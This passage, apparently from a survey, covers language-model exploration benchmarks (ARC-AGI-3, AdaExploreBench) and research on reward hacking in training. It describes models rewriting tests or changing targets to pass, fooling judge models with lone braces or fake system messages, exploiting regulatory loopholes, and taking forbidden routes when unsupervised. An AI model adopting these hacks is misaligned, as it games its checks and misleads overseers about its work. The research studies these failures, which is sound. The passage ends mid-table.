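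The models in these games also mostly had to choose each arm themselves. An agent with a code interpreter could write a bandit algorithm in a few lines and follow its output, which might close much of the gap that Schmied and colleagues found between calculating and acting. The evidence on tools is mixed. Harris and Slivkins tested models on a harder problem in which the payouts depended on numbers shown in each round, and GPT-4 with a Python interpreter outperformed GPT-5.2 without one. When they described the situations in words and used a more complicated payout rule, GPT-4o with the interpreter did worst of all the set-ups tested, and simple linear regression beat every model.

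## Language models in unfamiliar environments

A bandit player knows its options and its goal, which is to collect as much reward as it can. An agent in an unfamiliar game or piece of software may not know what its actions do, or even what counts as success, and can only find out by acting. Two benchmarks from 2026 test how well language models do this, and their results seem to conflict. The best models score close to 100% on one, while no model has reached 70% on the default version of the other.

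### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions, released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players aren't told what the keys do or how to win, and a model's prompt states only that it is playing a game and should win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols so that prior knowledge helps as little as possible. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. The designers aimed for levels that a random player would solve at most once in 10,000 tries, although random play can win some of the opening levels.

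A model's score on a level it completes is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *a* is the number of actions the model used and *h* is roughly the median number used by people who completed the level on first sight. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%. The foundation stops a model after five times the human number, so a completed level is worth at least 4%. Later levels count for more.

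The scoring also caps the extra credit for beating people. The foundation gives the example of a model that finds a two-action exploit on a level that takes people 20 actions. Without the cap, that result would dominate the average. With it, such an exploit earns hardly more than a good ordinary solution, so it is hard to tell from a high score whether a model found any.

The foundation says that humans can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. An individual player usually does worse than the group. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games.

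When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's flagship model reached 62.7% in September on the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own way of managing context. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2 in November, along with 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the GPT-6.2 score also came from a provider's harness.

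Many other recent models score far below this. In the same list, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 5.81% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.82%. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 2.55%, although it scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of static puzzles that supply all the evidence in advance. Differences in harness may account for part of the gap between models, but a model can evidently be good at inferring rules from examples and do very badly when it has to produce the examples itself.

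### Memory and the harness

OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and looked at how the test was run. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings changed: the model's private reasoning was kept from turn to turn, and the history was replaced with a summary when it grew too long (compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in making its models look good, and the public games are easier than the private ones, but both runs used the same model and games.

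ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on its semi-private games, which it does not publish. OpenAI's models have a setting for how much they reason before acting, and the table gives the percentage score at each level.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
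| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Both columns come from the same model, so the difference between them is an effect of the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning on OpenAI's harness beat Astra with maximum reasoning on the standard one by 34 points. TNW also admits that its earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain and one that the harness can't explain.

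Reasoning effort greatly affected scores on the standard harness but made almost no difference on OpenAI's. A plausible explanation is that a model that loses its reasoning must work out the game again on every turn, and extra effort lets it do so. But this can't fully explain the results, because with reasoning set to none there should be little reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2% on the standard harness to 96.7% on OpenAI's. ARC Prize did not test the two features of OpenAI's harness separately, so it isn't clear which of them raised the score.

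A model needs a record of what it has tried in order to choose an informative next step, as does the careful searcher in the ten-step example. Subtracting the effect of memory would therefore remove part of the model's ability to explore. Tests in a harness that discards the record will underestimate how well the same model explores in a product that keeps it.

This leaves open which harnesses are fair. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness designed by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had built the harness around three of the public games, so some of the problem-solving was theirs. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out harnesses made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol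 beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes results for both the standard harness and the providers' own. The higher figure is usually more relevant to assessing risk, because it better reflects how people will run the model.

### Exploration, planning and brute force

The score counts every action equally, whether the player is learning how the game works or carrying out a plan. Suppose people need 8 actions to learn a level's rules and 12 to win it. One model might take 16 actions to learn the rules and 12 to win, while another takes 8 to learn them and 20 to win. Both use 28 actions, so both score 51%. ARC Prize separates learning from execution for people by comparing the best first attempt with the shortest solution for someone who already understands the game, but it has not published the same comparison for Astra.

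This rule also does not penalize thinking. A model that has worked out how the game behaves can consider a hundred plans, and only the one it plays counts against it. ARC Prize describes Astra doing something like this. In its notes on each game, Astra used a private shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves it intended to make. In a separate test on a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for moving guards, and another that checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. The checking matters most here because a model can learn from a failed prediction which part of the game it has misunderstood.

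Simple search programs show roughly how far a player can get without this kind of understanding. In a 2025 preview competition with three hidden games, the winning program used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and tried those. It scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels. The runner-up built a graph of every screen it had seen and the actions that led from one to another, much like Go-Explore's archive. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* reports that it scored 6.71% and completed 13 levels. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both programs as covering as much of the space as possible in the hope of hitting a winning combination by chance. Both beat the 0.50% that the best language model scored at the full release, although on different games.

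A graph of visited screens is a form of directed exploration because it records which actions the program hasn't tried, but it is inefficient because the program treats all untried actions as equally worth trying. Astra, on OpenAI's harness at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A program that tries everything could not do this on levels designed to defeat random play. Astra must have chosen informative actions or generalised well from a few observations, and probably did both.

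Another possibility is that newer models were trained on similar tasks. ARC Prize's founders believe that the training data for leading models included a lot of material resembling the two earlier ARC benchmarks. As evidence, they cite a Gemini model that used the benchmark's colour code correctly although the prompt never mentioned it. They made the private ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones to prevent this from happening again, but a company could still generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The model might then learn to explore unfamiliar games in general, as LaMer did on a smaller scale, or it might only learn how designers of grid games think. Its scores wouldn't show which of these it had learned.

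Purpose-built systems have improved quickly too. Tufa Labs, which won the 2025 preview, also won the 2026 competition with a score of 72.56%, according to results released in December. Faisal reports that all the winning systems are open source and can run offline. An earlier Tufa Labs entry won a prize for the period to June, and ARC Prize describes it as a small open language model that plays by writing and running code. With the right tools built around it, a model can do well on these games without being among the largest.

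### Hidden rules that change

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests a different sort of discovery. The model plays, for example, a production supervisor handling a series of work orders. For each order, it sees eight numbers, such as the hours of labour remaining and whether the line is speeding up or slowing down. It picks one of four actions, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to another line. Only three of the eight numbers matter, and the model isn't told which.

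The rule that combines them belongs to one of four families, which the researchers explain to the model in advance:

- The three numbers add up, so a high value on one can make up for a low value on another.
- All three conditions must hold, and the weakest decides the outcome.
- Any one condition is enough, and the strongest decides.
- The model must check the numbers in a fixed order of priority, and the first clear one decides.

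An episode has 96 decisions in 12 batches of eight. Before each batch, the model may use up to 16 probes, which are cases it invents to see what each of the four actions would earn. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. One of the three relevant numbers is replaced by a different one, and another reverses its effect, so that a high value calls for less intervention instead of more, or vice versa.

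By default, the harness deletes each batch from the model's context after the model completes it, leaving only the payoffs, so the model must rely mainly on evidence it chose to collect. Wang and colleagues report calibrated accuracy, which gives partial credit for near misses and is scaled so that random choice averages 0% and perfect play scores 100%.

They ran 256 episodes with each of eight models, then varied the set-up in three ways. In one version, the rule never changed. In another, the rule changed as before, but the model could still see its past cases, choices and payoffs. In the last, the model had to make a minimum number of probes before every batch. They did not run these versions with Gemini 3.8 Flash. All columns except the second give calibrated accuracy in per cent.

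| Model | Default | Average probes, default | Fixed rule | Past cases kept | Forced probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | 50.6 | 33.8 | 38.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 41.1 | 51.5 | 32.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 13 | 22.8 | 36.5 | 22.0 |
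| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 8 | 12.4 | 28.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 5 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 4.1 |

Six of the eight models were clearly above chance before the rule changed. All six did worse afterward, losing 27 points on average in the first batch, and by the last two batches they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. Models were asked before the change and again at the end which numbers mattered and in which direction. In 36% of episodes, they gave exactly the same answer both times. They identified about a third of the replacements but only a ninth of the reversals.

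### More probes, and better ones

Wang and colleagues conclude that the quality of a model's probes matters more than the quantity. DeepSeek probed more than the two models that outperformed it. Forced probing raised the average number of probes across seven models from about 43 to 63, but accuracy fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance. GPT-6 Luna tripled its probes, and its accuracy fell by three points.

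However, across the paper's eight models, the number of probes correlates very strongly with accuracy (0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Stronger models probe more and also do better, but the forced-probing results suggest that probing is mostly a sign of their strength and not the cause of it.

The most informative probe depends on which families of rule are still possible, much as the expected information gain of an action depends on what the agent already believes. If the three relevant numbers are added together, a model can take one base case, change a single number at a time and watch how the payoffs move. Nine probes may be enough to find which of the eight numbers matter. If the weakest condition alone determines the payoff, the same method can mislead, because raising a number that isn't the weakest changes nothing and the model may dismiss it as irrelevant. The model then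 needs a base case in which a different condition is the weakest.

The main evidence that models probe poorly comes from the version in which they kept their past cases. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.4 points across the six models in the main comparison, and by 10.3 across all seven. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that models learn well from evidence but are bad at acquiring it. The contrast with forced probing seems to support this interpretation. Past cases helped and extra probes didn't, even though a past case shows only the chosen action's payoff and a probe shows the payoffs of all four actions.

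Another possible explanation is that the models copied what worked in similar earlier cases without learning the rule. A model can score well this way because past and future cases are drawn from much the same population. The results on the auxiliary questions support this explanation. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 12B each gained 16 points of accuracy when they kept their past cases, but GPT-6 Luna's score for naming the relevant numbers rose only from 57% to 60%, and Gemma 4 12B's fell from 53% to 50%. If these models had been good at learning rules from evidence and had lacked only the evidence, they should have become much better at stating the rule.

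A model that is given evidence may explore too little. Qwen3.8-27B was the only model that did worse when it could see its past cases. With them in view, it made 17 probes instead of 42 and almost never repeated an old probe after the rule changed. Repeating a probe is the most direct way to detect a rule change, because any difference in the payoffs must come from the rule. Within most of the stronger models, the model identified more of the change in episodes where it repeated more probes.

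In one episode that Wang and colleagues report in detail, GPT-6 Sol designed a good probe but apparently didn't learn from it. The model was scheduling production, and the rule had just changed so that a rising throughput trend called for more intervention instead of less. It set up two cases that were identical except for the trend, which was −1 in the first and +1 in the second. Between the first case and the second, the payoff for mild intervention fell from 0.67 to 0.51, while the payoff for the next stronger action rose from −0.08 to 0.12. These changes showed the new direction, but mild intervention was still the best action in both cases, and the model seems to have missed the shift. On a case in the next batch with a steeply negative trend, it chose the strongest action and earned −0.33 when 0.5 was available. At the end of the episode, it still reported the old direction.

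GPT-6 Sol's averages fit this. A fixed rule raised its accuracy by less than one point, and keeping past cases raised it by less than five. The changing rule and a shortage of evidence therefore explain little of what limits this model.

### Why the two tests disagree

Much of the conflict arises because the two benchmarks mostly tested different models. AdaExploreBench did not include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or any Claude model, which come close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The closest to an overlap is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which came third on AdaExploreBench with 52.9%, and whose October version scored 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. For this model, at least, ARC-AGI-3 looks like the harder test, even though it is supposedly saturated. Nobody has yet published results for Astra on hidden rules that change, and it may do much better than GPT-6 Sol.

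AdaExploreBench deliberately deletes completed cases to isolate what the model finds out for itself, whereas the harnesses behind the near-perfect game scores let the model keep as much as possible. Restoring the deleted cases helped most models, but much less than OpenAI's harness helped Astra.

The percentages also mean different things. On ARC-AGI-3, a model earns full marks on a level by matching a typical successful person, so it can score 100% and still be quite inefficient. On AdaExploreBench, 100% means choosing the best action every time. Human performance was not measured, and human judges assessed only whether the scenarios were plausible. A model can still score close to 100% without noticing the change of rule immediately. In the default version, the change alters the best action in about half of the later cases, so a model that knew both rules perfectly but took one whole batch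 to notice the change would get about 4 of its 96 decisions wrong.

The biggest difference between the games and AdaExploreBench may be how clear the feedback is. In the games, a wrong idea about a key usually fails immediately and visibly. Finishing a level confirms that the player has understood something, and the rules it has learned carry over to the next level. In AdaExploreBench, a wrong idea about one number may shift a payoff by a tenth of a point, a partly wrong rule still earns a decent score, and a belief that was right earlier may now be false. Models that settle early on a good-enough explanation have little reason to revise it, much as they settle on whichever option leads early in bandit games.

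Many software flaws are closer to the games in this respect, because an error message or a newly opened file gives clear feedback. A system whose owners quietly patch it is more like AdaExploreBench. ARC Prize warns that its games are deterministic, with closed-ended rules and goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

Neither test contains a planted flaw, so neither measures whether skill at exploring leads a model to find or use one. The PRO-LONG runs come closest to testing this, because Astra could execute its own code in a sandbox meant to isolate that code from other systems. ARC Prize observed no evidence that Astra tried to escape the sandbox, but Astra could make good progress by ordinary play, so it had little reason to look for another way.

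## Which loopholes a model finds during training

The models that played ARC-AGI-3 and AdaExploreBench had fixed weights. A model in training can also learn a hack by chance, if it produces a flawed answer that the verifier accepts. The verifier is the program or model that decides whether an answer earns reward. It may have a dozen flaws, but the model tends to learn to exploit only one or two of them.

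### What GRPO reinforces

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, reinforces the answers to a prompt that score above their group's average. In the simplest case, the verifier gives an answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, then adjusts the weights so that the words in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the words in answers with a negative advantage less likely. The advantage of answer *i* is

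$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where *r* is the answer's reward, the barred *r* is the group's average and *s* is the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts one answer out of eight, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of the six has an advantage of only 0.54. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

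GRPO directly reinforces a wrong answer only if the model samples it and the verifier accepts it. It then treats the answer exactly like a correct one. No update directly reinforces a wrong answer that the model never samples, just as none strengthens camera-covering in Turner's robot. If the model often samples a wrong answer but the verifier always rejects it, training makes that answer rarer.

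### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction that they could make before training. They define a flaw's exposure as

$$\text{exposure} = \hat{p} \times a$$

where *p̂* is the share of the starting model's answers that have the flaw, and *a* is the share of such answers that the verifier accepts. Suppose 2% of a model's answers have a certain flaw, the verifier accepts 60% of those, and each training step uses 256 answers. The model then collects 256 × 0.02 × 0.60, or about 3.1, rewarded hacks per step. A second flaw that the verifier accepts 90% of the time, but that appears in only 0.5% of answers, brings in about 1.2. Someone who tested only the verifier would worry more about the second flaw, but the first has the higher exposure.

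The experiment used seven language models as verifiers, each judging answers to maths problems by comparing them with the correct ones. Some judges of this kind accept a lone opening brace as a correct answer, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The researchers collected 14 such patterns, including random characters, false claims of authority and fake system messages. They submitted an example of each to every judge on 471 problems and measured how often the judge was fooled.

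The model being trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced these patterns by itself. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers matched any of them. Even if a judge had accepted every one, a full 300-step run would have contained about eight rewarded hacks. In three control runs with no further help, no hack became established.

The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by flawed ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They varied these percentages across three starting models, so that each pattern was rare in one and common in another while the judge's tendency to overrate it stayed the same.

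Of the 36 main runs, 33 began from these models and three were the controls. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited once wrong answers of that type that the judge accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs. They then did six runs with only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors, and four in which a rule blocked one of the patterns. The table gives the number of runs in which each measure correctly identified the first flaw exploited.

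| Measure | Main runs (12) | Two patterns planted (6) | One pattern blocked (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Production rate alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the winning flaw had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest production rate. Exposure also predicted roughly when a flaw would take over, because the number of steps before takeover was almost inversely proportional to exposure. On Lyu and colleagues' fitted curve, the flaw with 3.1 rewarded hacks per step would take over at around step 89. In the main runs, models never exploited a flaw that began below 1.92 rewarded hacks per step.

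In four runs, the researchers blocked one hacking pattern to simulate a developer who patches one flaw and continues training. Hacking still appeared in all four. When they blocked the pattern that had dominated the original run, a different one became dominant after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

The 12-out-of-12 result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 12 runs began from just three fine-tuned models and so are not independent. Acceptance rate alone also did well at the easier task of separating flaws that were ever exploited from those that weren't, ranking an exploited flaw above an unexploited one about 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. The study covered only one small model and 14 known patterns. A developer can't measure the exposure of a flaw that nobody has thought of, although reading a large sample of accepted answers might reveal such a flaw.

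Exposure also predicts only which flaw the model exploits first. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the other pattern had replaced the first by step 300, even though it started with only 0.89 to 1.46 rewarded hacks per step. Once one hack fills most of a group, the group's average reward is the rate at which the judge accepts that hack, so only an answer that the judge accepts more often can become more common. Training therefore favours hacks the model already produces at first and more reliable ones later, provided the model still samples them.

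### Why hard problems matter

The model learned to exploit flaws only on hard problems, which it had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, it did not learn to exploit any flaw, even when as many as 9.4 hacks per step were rewarded.

GRPO's advantage formula explains much of this. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all answers early in training, so an accepted hack was often the only success in its group and had a typical advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted more than 60%, and the advantage fell to 0.7 or 0.8. A hack that the judge accepts 60% of the time therefore succeeds far more often than the average answer on a hard problem but slightly less often on an easy one, where training will tend to remove it.

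Lyu and colleagues capture this with a second score, which multiplies the production rate by

$$\frac{a - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where *q* is the share of all the starting model's answers that the judge accepts. This accounts for their one wrong prediction in the runs with a blocked pattern. The flaw they had expected to win had an acceptance rate of 30%, hardly better than the 26% for answers in general, and it never took off. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the gap, but it held when the researchers compared advantages within a single source.

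Developers have good reason to train on hard problems, because a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all succeed. But hard problems also make hacks more valuable. As the model improves, these problems become easy for it, and some hacks should lose their advantage unless developers supply harder problems.

### Where the first hack comes from

If a model can't learn a hack that it never samples, something must first lead it to sample the hack, and contaminated training data is one possible cause. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model must combine some numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target to a number it can reach, or rewriting the test so that everything passes. The researchers also checked each answer against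 the original puzzle, but didn't use this check in the reward.

When the researchers trained eight models on this task with GRPO, two learned to hack. They then took the other six and first fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Following common practice, they had kept every solution that passed the test. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, so about 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, were hacks.

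After fine-tuning on data that included hacks, followed by reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96% of the puzzles when tested at zero temperature. With the hacks removed from the fine-tuning data, the same training left hacking near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles without hacking. A rewritten test always passes, so nearly every attempt at this hack is rewarded, and reinforcement learning can amplify it even if the model rarely tries it at first.

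The examples affected some models more than others. Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked at all, and the hacking rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%. In a separate test on three small models, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. All three models were slowest to start hacking when 5% of the examples were hacks. One model eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% at all three percentages, so for that model the percentage affected only how soon it reached that rate.

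The examples may also determine which hack a model learns. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, one of the ways o4-mini had cheated. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that had learned to hack without any examples, always changed the target. The two models differ in size as well as in training, so the examples may not explain the difference.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's researchers studied reward hacking in the company's own production coding environments. They described the hacks to the models beforehand, either in synthetic documents added to the training data or in hints in the instructions. Reinforcement learning then made hacking habitual, and the models went on to behave badly in situations unrelated to coding tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code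 for safety research. The study is strong evidence about what can follow once a model has learned to hack, but little evidence about whether the models would have discovered those hacks themselves, since the researchers had described them.

Attempts to repeat the study with open models have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, found that the models reliably learned to hack but became more broadly misaligned only in some cases. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clear increase in misalignment with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave the model hints about the hacks and used 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that a correct program would fail. This is the extreme case of a hard problem, since nearly all the reward comes from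 hacking.

Jose and Stastny also tried adding about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. They hoped that a model that saw hacking as acceptable could learn it without becoming misaligned. But the documents sped up the hacking, and models in nearly every run were hacking within 10 to 15 steps. The models also became more misaligned, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had only the hints. Putting a similar message in the instructions during training did prevent the wider misalignment, as it had in Anthropic's study, although Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from it.

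### Hacks that nobody planted

Other hacks have emerged from ordinary training. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for assistants that use tools, describes an agent trained with the benchmark's own verifier as the reward. On search tasks, where success required a single action such as sending the answer, the agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complex code. The code overwhelmed the language model that judged part of the result, and the judge wrongly accepted it. Adding a general style check stopped the exploit.

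In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a model on maths problems, using a verifier to reward its answers and GPT-4o to check the verifier's decisions. With one verifier, the reward rose well above the level supported by GPT-4o's checks after about 450 steps, and training eventually collapsed. This verifier had scored very highly on a fixed set of answers, while the less accurate model it was made from did not cause the problem. Lyu and colleagues later tested the same two verifiers on hard problems with planted patterns. The model being trained learned to exploit the more accurate verifier in all three runs and the other in one. The more accurate verifier accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other, a weakness that its accuracy on ordinary answers didn't reveal.

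It is less clear why Huang and colleagues needed no planting. Their longer training can't be the whole explanation, because at the rate of Lyu and colleagues' unassisted model, 450 steps of 256 answers would produce only about a dozen rewarded hacks. Huang and colleagues' model probably wrote such answers more often to begin with, which a test of the verifier alone would not detect.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic search for hacks that nobody had planted in a model. The researchers turned 32 real regulations into simulated environments, leaving out the amendments that had later closed known loopholes. The model Qwen3-30B-A3B read the rules and scoring criteria and wrote a plan, and a simulator scored the result. The researchers never instructed the model to look for loopholes. After each round, they updated its instructions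 to ban any loophole that had worked.

Over the course of training, the model found 61% of the historical loopholes. It may have read about some of them during pretraining, since they come from news reports and policy documents. The set-up also encouraged exploration more than ordinary training does. A plan that reused a banned loophole earned nothing, and a valid plan earned extra for beating the best score so far. Sampling was still random and undirected, but the reward pushed the model away from what it had already found, much as a novelty bonus would. The list of bans may also have given it a hint.

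### Can training find what the base model lacks?

The base model's habits influence which hacks training finds, but researchers disagree about how much they limit the possibilities. Lyu and colleagues cite Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) for the view that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly reweights outputs that the base model already samples. If so, training seldom produces new hacks and mainly makes existing ones more common, and a developer could discover most of the likely hacks in advance by sampling the base model many times. The opposing view is that training can build up strategies that no practical amount of sampling from the base model would produce.

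Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on which hacks a model finds. They drew as many plans from the untrained model as reinforcement learning had used. These plans contained 54% of the historical loopholes, close to the 61% found during training. If the two sets largely overlap, the untrained model could already find most of what training discovered. When they showed the untrained model the growing list of bans without updating its weights, it found only 43%, so the feedback helped mainly in combination with training.

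Part of the disagreement comes from the word "absent". A language model gives almost every possible answer some tiny probability, so the practical question is how many samples it would take to see a given answer. Suppose a hack requires two unusual moves, and the model makes each of them once in 1,000 answers. Both appear together about once in a million answers, so a run of 76,800 answers, as in Lyu and colleagues' study, has about a 7% chance of containing the full hack even once. If the first move earns some reward by itself, training makes it common, and the full hack then appears about once in 1,000 answers, or about once every four training steps.

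By this reasoning, training can go well beyond the base model if a flawed verifier gives partial credit, but hardly at all if it rewards only the complete hack. The Gaia2 agent's increasingly complex code looks like the first case, as does box-riding in hide-and-seek, where each earlier skill had earned reward on its own. The hacks in Lyu and colleagues' study are single short strings, so they can't show how far training can build a hack step by step.

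### Getting stuck for lack of exploration

So far, more variety in a model's answers has meant more chances to find a hack. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that too little variety can also cause hacking. They converted small grid worlds from earlier safety research into text and used GRPO to train four versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models received one score, and the researchers kept a second score hidden that measured what they wanted.

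In a world called Boat Race, the model is supposed to drive laps of a circuit, and it earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. The trained models learned to step on and off a single arrow, earning about 22 points on the visible score and about zero on the hidden one. In Absent Supervisor, the short route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The visible score includes the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, and the models learned to take the short route.

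Çağatan and Zhao put this down to the models' initial competence. A model that can already read the grid heads straight for the nearest reward, finds the hack at once and never samples the alternative, so GRPO has nothing better to reinforce. RL² got stuck on the safe slot machine in a similar way. The researchers tried several remedies:

- Prompts telling the model to consider unexplored areas delayed the hack in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it.
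- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- GiGPO, which gives separate credit to individual steps, led to the same behaviour as GRPO.
- A small entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choice of words varied, had no effect on the hacks. A bonus ten times larger made its output incoherent.

The entropy bonus that failed encouraged the model to vary individual words. This doesn't make a model commit to a different route for a whole episode, just as random button presses didn't get Atari agents through Montezuma's Revenge. Each group also contained only four attempts. If a model takes the safe route 1% of the time, about 96% of such groups won't include it.

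But better exploration probably would not have prevented these two hacks. Before any training, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove proper laps in Boat Race and earned 24 points on the visible score, hardly more than the 22 that the trained models got from hacking. In Absent Supervisor, the forbidden route gives more reward whenever the supervisor is away. Even if a model had sampled the intended behaviour in either environment, the reward would have given it little or no reason to prefer that behaviour.

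The argument works better for a third world, Island Navigation, where the visible and hidden scores are the same. The agent loses a point with each step, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or falls into the water. The smaller models learned to walk into the water because dying quickly lost fewer points than wandering. Reaching the goal was worth far more, so further exploration here would have given training a better behavior to reinforce. One run with the largest model reached the goal and scored close to the maximum.

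Whether exploration during training leads a model towards a hack or away from one depends on which behaviour earns more reward once the model has sampled both. With wider exploration, a model finds the hack sooner if the hack earns more, but a model that has settled on something worse can be rescued if the intended solution earns more. Researchers can also train models to deliberately under-explore, so a model that tries few alternatives during training may still be capable of exploring.

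## Whether agents notice and use exploits within reach

Researchers can test a trained model by placing a shortcut in its environment. Because they know where the shortcut is, they can count how often the model comes across it and how often it then uses it. Other researchers have asked models to find shortcuts, which measures capability rather than propensity.

### Solutions left in plain view

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete task solutions in the environments of three benchmarks, a method they call solution injection. In Terminal-Bench, agents do computing tasks by typing commands, and in SWE-Bench Verified they repair real software. For both, the researchers put the solution in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents handle email, payments and other errands through a command-line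 program, the researchers added a command that, according to its help entry, "returns the complete solution to this task".

An attempt counts as a discovery if the agent runs a command whose output reveals that the solution exists. It counts as an interaction if any of the agent's commands refers to the solution, for example to read it. If *c* out of *n* attempts at a task include an interaction, the researchers estimate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would include one as

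$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and average this over all tasks. An agent that interacts with the solution in 3 of 10 attempts scores 30% for a single attempt and about 92% for five.

The table gives single-attempt rates as percentages. The first two columns show the range across three models: OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning fine-tuned on terminal tasks. The last two columns show how often gpt-oss-120b completed the task.

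| Benchmark | Discovered the solution | Interacted with it | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81 | 37–50 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
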